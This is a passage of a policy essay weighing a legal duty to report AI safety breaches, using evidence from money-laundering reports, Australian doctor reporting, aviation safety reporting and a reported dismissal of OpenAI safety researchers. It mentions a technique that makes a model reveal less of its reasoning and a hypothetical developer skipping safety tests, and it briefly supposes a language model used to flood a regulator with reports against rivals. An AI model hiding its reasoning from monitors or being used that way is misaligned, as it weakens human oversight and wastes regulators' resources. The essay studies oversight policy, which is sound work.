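UK businesses filed 866,616 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2025, according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). The number is no longer growing, having fallen by 0.6% from the year before. The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds* puts the peak at roughly 901,000 in 2021–22.

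Banks file about 85% of the reports and accountants less than 1%, according to the National Crime Agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports*. The imbalance is more extreme in Cyprus, where crypto firms sent 20,570 of the 24,092 reports in 2025, lawyers 33 and accountants 28, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus receives more than 24,000 suspicious financial activity reports in one year* (2026). Businesses that handle huge numbers of transactions send most of the reports. Professionals who learn things in the course of their work, such as lawyers and accountants, send very few, and AI staff have more in common with them.

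The UK's reports helped deny suspected criminals £230.4 million in the year ending 2023, or 36% of the value of all assets denied that year, according to the UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report*. But that total doesn't show how many reports contributed, and a few very good ones could account for much of it.

Officials have to decide how to answer one type of report. A business that finds a transaction suspicious can ask the agency for a defence against money laundering, which is in effect permission to go ahead. Businesses made 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, about 7% of all reports. The Paypers credits the requests, together with greater enforcement capacity, for a record £383 million in restrained assets.

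The National Crime Agency picks out the most sensitive of the other reports for investigation and makes nearly all the rest available to law enforcement through a secure channel. Storing reports for later use suits money laundering, because a name that means nothing today may match a suspect in two years. It would suit AI badly, because a report that B skipped its tests loses much of its value if it sits in a database until after B releases the model.

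In Cyprus, the financial intelligence unit passed information to police and other departments 572 times in 2025, or about once for every 42 reports it received. One referral can draw on several reports, so this ratio is not a success rate. The unit said the quality of reports had improved, partly because of better guidance, but it still received some that explained the suspicion poorly or lacked supporting documents.

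A smaller British scheme may be a better guide to AI. The Office of Trade Sanctions Implementation received 178 reports in the year to March 2026, more than 60% of them from financial firms with a duty to report, according to Mondaq's *Trade Sanctions Developments* (2026). Its own intelligence staff started only 6% of new cases. The office would have had far fewer leads without the duty, and 178 reports are few enough for officials to read. It took no enforcement action of its own that year, though it referred 40 older cases to the tax authority for possible criminal enforcement. It is therefore too early to say how many of the reports were true.

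Reports can be very useful when most of the people making them chose to speak. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, more than 40% of whistleblowers' disclosures in 2025/26 led to direct action and another 53% informed its wider work (Mondaq, *FCA*, 2026). "Direct action" is the regulator's own category and doesn't necessarily mean that the allegation was true. Even so, a legislature should be careful not to make disclosures of this quality harder to find among reports that people file only to protect themselves.

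### A worked example

In an invented example, an agency receives 100 reports a year, investigates them all, and finds that 40 describe real breaches. The legislature then introduces a duty to report, backed by a heavy fine, and the agency receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 60 describe real breaches. The duty has worked in one sense, because 20 more real breaches have been reported. But the agency can still investigate only 100 reports a year.

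| Situation | Reports | Real breaches among them | Investigations | Breaches found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the duty | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| After, choosing reports at random | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | About 6 |
| After, with good screening | 1,000 | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| After, with staff to investigate everything | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 60 |

If the agency chose reports at random, it would have to investigate about 667 to find 40 breaches, the number it found before the duty. To find 40 with only 100 investigations, its staff would have to select two-thirds of the true reports and no more than 60 of the 940 false ones, about 6%. They would have to do better still to justify the duty.

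No real agency would choose reports at random. The 1,000 reports presumably still include those from the 100 people who would have reported without a threat, and theirs are probably better than average. The agency could try to identify these people by asking everyone who reports whether they saw the evidence themselves, how likely they think a breach is, and which document would settle the matter.

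Someone who files only to avoid a fine has little reason to exaggerate, since a report marked "probably nothing" protects her just as well. A company trying to hurt a rival would mark everything as urgent, so the agency should also track how often each company's urgent reports turn out to be true.

### What is different about AI

There are few leading AI developers, and not many people learn about one while working for another organisation. Suppose 5,000 employees of developers, evaluators and suppliers do. If they sent reports at the same rate as Illinois receives requests for investigation from all sources, the Authority would get about 240 a year. The comparison is invented, but 240 is much closer to the sanctions office's workload than to the National Crime Agency's.

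Many of the reports would also concern the same event. A bank that files 1,000 reports may be describing 1,000 customers, but if 50 people had reported the Hugging Face intrusion, officials would have had 50 accounts of one incident, some with details that the others lacked.

The Authority could still face a flood of reports if the duty covered public facts, which the sample clause excludes, or if companies automated their reporting. A developer could have a language model search every rival's safety documents for gaps and report each one at almost no cost. In Takáts's model, c, the cost of reporting, would fall close to zero, and even a small fine for failing to report would make the company report everything. Requiring an executive to sign each report would raise the cost again.

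Because there are few insiders, each one's silence is more likely to keep a breach from the Authority. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one witness in five reports when reporting is only permitted and two in three when it is required. If only one person knows of a breach, the duty raises the chance that the Authority hears about it from 20% to 67%. If five people know and decide independently, the chance rises from 67% to more than 99%. If 20 people know, it is already about 99% without the duty. The duty therefore adds most when very few people know, which is also when B can most easily guess who reported the breach.

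Witnesses at the same company don't decide independently whether to report a breach. They have the same managers, and as the doctors' survey suggests, some assume that somebody else will report it. So the chance that five colleagues all stay silent may be about as high as the chance that one does.

Finally, missing a single safety breach could matter far more than missing a money launderer. In the worked example, the agency has to investigate 900 extra reports to find 20 extra breaches, or 45 for each breach. If an investigation costs $50,000, each extra breach costs $2.25 million to find. That would be a poor use of money if most breaches were late paperwork. But if just one in 100 would otherwise lead to $1 billion of damage, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, finding a breach is worth $10 million on average, provided officials can then prevent the damage.

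So if AI breaches are as dangerous as many supporters of a duty believe, a government should be willing to pay to investigate a lot of false alarms. The money has to go to the agency that reads the reports, because a duty without extra investigators could result in the agency finding 6 breaches instead of 40. Even a generous budget might not be enough at first, since many of the people who could tell from B's logs whether it ran the tests already work for B or its competitors.

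## Whether a duty would make staff and companies speak less freely

Much of what the industry knows about safety problems never reaches a regulator. Staff ask friends at other companies for advice, companies warn each other about flaws, and people write down their worries. A duty to report could have a chilling effect on all of this, meaning that people say, write or ask less because they fear the consequences. The Authority might then receive more reports while everyone else learned less about safety problems, and officials could not count the conversations that the duty had prevented.

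### What people might stop saying

Suppose an engineer at B is uneasy about the skipped tests and phones a friend at A to ask whether she is overreacting. The friend can tell her how A dealt with something similar and encourage her to go to her managers. If the law required the friend to report the skipped tests, the engineer might not phone.

Companies might share less too. B's lawyers would know that anyone at A who found a serious gap in the shared records had to report it, so they might remove details before A saw the records or advise B to run its tests alone. Both companies would then lose much of the benefit of a joint test, which is that outsiders notice what a developer's own staff have missed.

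People might also write less down. A duty penalises someone for ignoring what she knew, and the best proof of what she knew is often a message she wrote. If A's engineer types "did B ever run these?" into a work chat, she creates evidence that a regulator could use against her. She can avoid that by asking in person, but then a colleague who notices another gap six months later won't find her question. The American nuclear rule gives managers a similar reason to put off paperwork.

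Staff and companies already hold back without a duty. B's engineer may stay silent because B could dismiss her for talking. Legal protection from retaliation could reduce that fear, but it would not remove the worry a duty would add about what her friend would have to do next. Companies already withhold information to protect trade secrets and avoid lawsuits. To blame a duty for silence, we would need evidence that people became quieter after it started or are quieter where it applies.

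### Australian doctors who treat other doctors

The best place to look is Australia, where a doctor may have to report a colleague who comes to her as a patient. Under the national law that took effect in 2010, health practitioners must notify the regulator, Ahpra, about certain conduct by other practitioners. Goiran, Kay and colleagues, in *Mandatory reporting of health professionals*, set out the original rule. It applied when a practitioner's work led her to a reasonable belief that another practitioner had:

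- practised while intoxicated by alcohol or drugs
- engaged in sexual misconduct connected with the job
- put the public at risk of substantial harm because of an impairment, such as an illness or addiction
- put the public at risk of harm by departing significantly from professional standards.

The duty applied to 14 professions, as well as to employers and educators. *Mandatory reports of concerns about the health, performance and conduct* (2014) describes it as unusually far-reaching by international standards.

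Western Australia exempts practitioners from the duty when they learn of the problem by treating the person concerned. They can still report voluntarily, and may have an ethical responsibility to. Goiran, a member of the state's parliament, and his co-authors want the whole country to adopt the exemption. They cite a New Zealand critic, Coates, who warned in 2001 that a duty would make practitioners less open about their mistakes. Coates also expected some practitioners to avoid situations where they might discover a colleague's impairment, because they would then have to deal with it. An AI engineer could similarly avoid discovering a breach by not opening the folder with B's test results.

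Many people who support health workers believe the duty discourages those workers from seeking help. *The Essential Network (TEN)*, a study of an Australian mental health service for health professionals, reports that stakeholders mentioned stigma more often than any other barrier and commonly linked it to mandatory reporting. They described colleagues who avoided treatment that would appear in their medical records. This is the closest the Australian evidence comes to showing that people keep information out of records, but these are opinions about what health workers do, and the study did not count how many had gone without treatment.

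Bismark, Spittal and colleagues (2016), in *Reporting of health practitioners by their treating practitioner*, looked for firmer evidence and found little. Advisory services for doctors in some states reportedly received fewer referrals after the law began, but nobody knew whether other services had received more, and doctors had been reluctant to seek help even before the law. Australia also changed much of its system for regulating health workers at the same time, so reports from before and after the law could not simply be compared.

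The researchers found that practitioners rarely used the duty to report their own patients. Of 846 mandatory reports between November 2011 and January 2013, only 64 came from someone treating the person reported, and only 14 of those came from the patient's regular care provider. In 50 of the 64, the reporter described an obstacle to managing the danger through treatment, such as a patient who did not understand the risk or lied to obtain drugs.

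The duty could have reduced candour even though it led to few reports. Bismark and her colleagues estimated that at least 1,000 Australian doctors a year are impaired in their ability to practise, but only 16 of the 64 reports by treating practitioners concerned doctors. If the duty discouraged just 2% of those 1,000 from getting treatment, that would be 20 doctors a year, more than treating practitioners reported. The comparison is rough, because the study left out New South Wales and the doctors whom colleagues reported were probably among the most dangerous. But an effect of 2% would be very hard to detect in referral figures, and it could still cancel out much of the benefit.

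Practitioners also seem to have applied the duty less strictly than the law required. The law made no exception for patients who were cooperating with treatment, yet Bismark and colleagues concluded that practitioners were reluctant to report patients whose treatment was going well. That reluctance probably kept some patients in care, but it could not reassure people who had not yet made an appointment, because they could not know how their doctor would apply the law.

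The duty may even have helped some patients. The Medical Republic's *Pros and cons of mandatory reporting* describes a later interview study in which several clinicians said they had used the threat of a report as a "lever" to get a colleague into care. In the same way, A's engineer could tell her counterpart at B that she will have to report the missing results unless he produces them. But these clinicians were already seeing the patient, so their accounts don't cover the people who stayed away.

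#### What happened when Australia raised the threshold

In 2019, all states except Western Australia raised the threshold at which treating practitioners must report an impaired colleague. The colleague's work previously had to carry a risk of *substantial harm*, but the treating practitioner must now believe that it carries a *substantial risk* of harm. Bismark, Hettiarachchi and colleagues (2026) found in *Health Impairment Notifications About Doctors to the Australian Medical Regulator, 2012–2022* that treating practitioners made fewer than 20 mandatory reports about doctors in every year of the study, and that the number did not fall substantially after 2019.

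The higher threshold therefore appears to have reduced reports to the regulator only slightly. Whether it made doctors more willing to seek help is unknown, because report counts do not record who sought treatment. The mental health service in the TEN study opened in 2020, after the change. The people around it were still trying to explain the reporting rules to frightened health workers, and a better threshold does little good if the workers it should reassure do not understand it.

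The same figures suggest that some doctors report patients even when they do not have to. Treating practitioners sent 166 notifications about impaired doctors over the decade, and 61 of these, more than a third, were voluntary.

*Medical Student Registration and Mandatory Reporting 2022* (2023), a policy from the Australian Medical Students' Association (AMSA), goes further and says that Western Australia's exemption makes people more willing to seek help and does not endanger patients. That may be right, but AMSA is campaigning for the exemption. Comparing doctors' use of health services in Western Australia and the other states would be a better test, but neither of Bismark's studies does this.

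The Australian evidence suggests that people worry about a duty like this even when others rarely report under it, but nobody has measured how much the duty silences them. B's engineer might be easier to silence than a sick doctor, because she is calling only for advice, while the doctor needs treatment. But a report would mainly threaten the engineer's employer, whereas the doctor could lose her own licence.

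### Pilots who report their own mistakes

American aviation tries to encourage people to report safety problems by offering them something in return. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

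The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme soon afterwards. Many pilots would not confide in the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report, and an analyst may call for details. NASA then removes the names and shares the lessons across the industry. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes.

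The scheme also gives limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the pilot or suspend her licence as long as she reported to NASA within ten days, broke the rule inadvertently, and has no recent record of violations. It can still record the violation. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

The scheme has received well over a million reports, which is good evidence that people will describe their mistakes if they trust the recipient and gain from doing so. It's harder to tell how much the immunity contributed, because the scheme also offers confidentiality. Reporting is also voluntary, and the immunity rewards pilots for reporting their own mistakes, not another airline's. For AI, the scheme is a better model for persuading B to admit that it skipped its tests than for making A's engineer report B.

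### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. The case shows how risky contact with outside organisations can be even without a duty to report. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reprinted from The Wall Street Journal.

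Two of the researchers worked on problems that required them to deal with outsiders. Balesni wanted developers to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Many current models write out their working before they answer, and staff can read it for signs of trouble. A developer might get a more capable model by giving up readable reasoning, so each company has a reason to do so unless its rivals promise not to. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for such an agreement. Balesni wrote a similar one and says he shared it with Greenblatt, without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

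Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. People at OpenAI disagreed about how much METR should see. Korbak worried that it would get too little access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president responsible for research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property.

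On 1 September the news site The Information published a story about a secret technique, used in OpenAI's Astra model, that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security team called in several staff, including the three researchers, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI called all three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

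#### The company's account

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, which Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints in full, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said the company forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They also said many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations.

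OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, without linking the dismissals to contact with METR. But an AFP report of 1 October, published by The Standard as *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, had said that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

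#### The researchers' account

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they were not The Information's source and do not know who was. They add that the leak damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Greenblatt also denies passing confidential information to The Information.

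Korbak says that OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job and that disappearing messages are a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. In the letter, the three say that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while Korbak worked on it, and that he tried to follow the rules as they stood.

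Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported within minutes the one sensitive email she opened by accident. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

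#### What the dispute shows about fear

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what information it believes the researchers mishandled, and it may not be able to say without revealing more of it. The researchers can't prove that they never disclosed anything, especially if some of the messages no longer exist.

In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. That may turn out to describe Korbak's case fairly, but it does not fit the reason Wang says she was given, and OpenAI disputes the researchers' account.

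The dismissals could frighten other staff whichever side is right, because nobody has told them which conversations went too far. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody appears to have surveyed OpenAI's staff. Still, the worry reached Congress. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, that 20 House Democrats had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers.

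Whistleblowing law might not have helped either Balesni or Korbak. The published accounts describe one man negotiating a common safety policy and the other helping an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to. Most whistleblowing statutes protect reports to a regulator about a broken law, and neither account describes one. A legislature could fully protect A's engineer for reporting B and still leave her exposed in almost every other safety conversation with outsiders.

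A company may tightly control its staff's conversations with outside assessors even when the assessors have no legal duty to report it, as OpenAI's later agreements show. In November OpenAI announced that METR and three other organisations would assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, may have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report.

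Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the article takes these terms from Apollo's announcement. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

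If the law also required assessors to report any serious breach they found, a developer would have another reason to control which staff they speak to. Legislators could prevent this by giving assessors a right to interview staff in private.

### What surveys of technologists can tell us

Surveys of people in the industry cover fear and distrust in the absence of a duty. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which campaigns for better whistleblower protection, has asked current and former staff of leading AI companies about reporting. Its *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*, a response to a 2025 report for California's governor, says that an "extremely low" share of current insiders trusted the government to handle reports quickly and knowledgeably. These results were preliminary, and the group gives neither the percentage nor the number of respondents. One American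 insider said they would not approach a regulator without knowing whom to contact.

The 2023 survey of 1,304 BCS members is better documented, but it covered IT professionals in general. Only about 250 of them had faced an ethical challenge in the past year, and some reported threats of dismissal or disciplinary action. Tech Monitor quotes one manager whose employer reprimanded him for raising an issue and threatened his job if he did it again. The survey shows that such threats happen, but not how often they happen at AI developers.

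Staff may also hold back from outsiders whom their employer has invited in. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) examine how an independent reviewer could check whether a developer follows its own framework. They list employees' self-censorship among the practical obstacles. But they also cite earlier research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

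Both are plausible, and the difference may depend on who the employee expects will see her answers. Homewood and colleagues expect the reviewer to report in detail to the company's management and board, so an employee who fears her manager might say little unless the reviewer promises to leave out her name. A reviewer with a legal duty to report could not promise to keep the matter inside the company, though the law could still let him keep her name secret.

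### Exemptions that might keep people talking

A legislature could reduce the damage by exempting some conversations from the duty. None of the exemptions below has been properly tested in AI, and the evidence from other fields varies a lot.

Exempting what staff learn in joint safety research would give companies the clearest reassurance. But A's engineer learned of the skipped tests that way, so she would not have to report them. B could even mention a breach in a research meeting so that nobody at A had to report it.

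A narrower exemption could cover a safety problem that B volunteers, such as a weakness in its monitoring, but not signs that B has hidden a breach. Staff who chose to report anyway would keep their legal protection. Australia has a similar exemption for practitioners doing certain quality assurance work, but the studies of its reporting law do not show whether the exemption made hospitals more open. The voluntary reports by treating practitioners are modest evidence that people may still report when they are exempt.

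**Asking for advice.** This exemption has somewhat better support, because people who report clearly want advice. In the 2016 Australian study, 56 of the 64 treating practitioners mentioned consulting an insurer, lawyer, manager or peer before reporting. Australia exempts practitioners who provide legal advice or indemnity insurance, but not every colleague someone might ask. The figures don't show that an exemption makes people more likely to seek advice.

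The sample clause already excludes legally privileged information. A legislature could add:

> A person need not report facts she learns only because somebody asked her in confidence for advice about whether or how to raise a safety concern. This does not remove any duty of the person who asked.

With the exemption, B's engineer could phone her friend at A about the breach without forcing the friend to report B. The clause covers only breaches by other organisations, so B's engineer would not have to report her own employer either. The exemption would mean fewer reports, but the friend could encourage B's engineer to report the breach herself, as she has seen far more of the evidence.

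Australia's experience suggests that raising the threshold for how serious a breach must be need not greatly reduce the number of reports, at least when there were few to begin with. It doesn't show that people then speak more freely. To do so, B's engineer would have to know before she speaks whether her words will trigger a report, and the term "serious breach" is too vague for that. A short list of examples, such as falsifying test results or hiding a dangerous capability from a regulator, would help more than adding another adjective to the term. Staff would also not have to report every doubt for fear of a penalty.

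**Immunity for prompt self-reporting.** The strongest evidence for any of these proposals comes from aviation, but it concerns individuals who report honest mistakes. An AI law could waive the fine if B told the Authority about an inadvertent breach within ten days of discovering it, preserved its records and fixed the problem. B would then have a reason to encourage its staff to report problems internally, and the sample clause already excuses A's engineer from repeating facts she knows the Authority has.

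The immunity should not cover a company that knowingly skipped tests to release a model sooner. A pilot gains nothing by misreading an instruction, but such a company saves time and might willingly confess afterwards if it faced no penalty. The immunity also should not take away a victim's right to sue.

None of these exemptions directly addresses people's reluctance to write things down. The sample clause could help, because it gives a defence to someone who considered the facts carefully, and a dated note explaining why she did not report would be her best evidence. A's engineer would therefore have a reason to record her doubts, provided that A does not treat the note as disloyalty.

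Developers can also remove some of the fear without waiting for a law, by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with outsiders. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to do this. Anthropic announced a similar policy in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, Anthropic said its employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. An employee can follow that rule without guessing whether she will lose her job over a conversation about safety.
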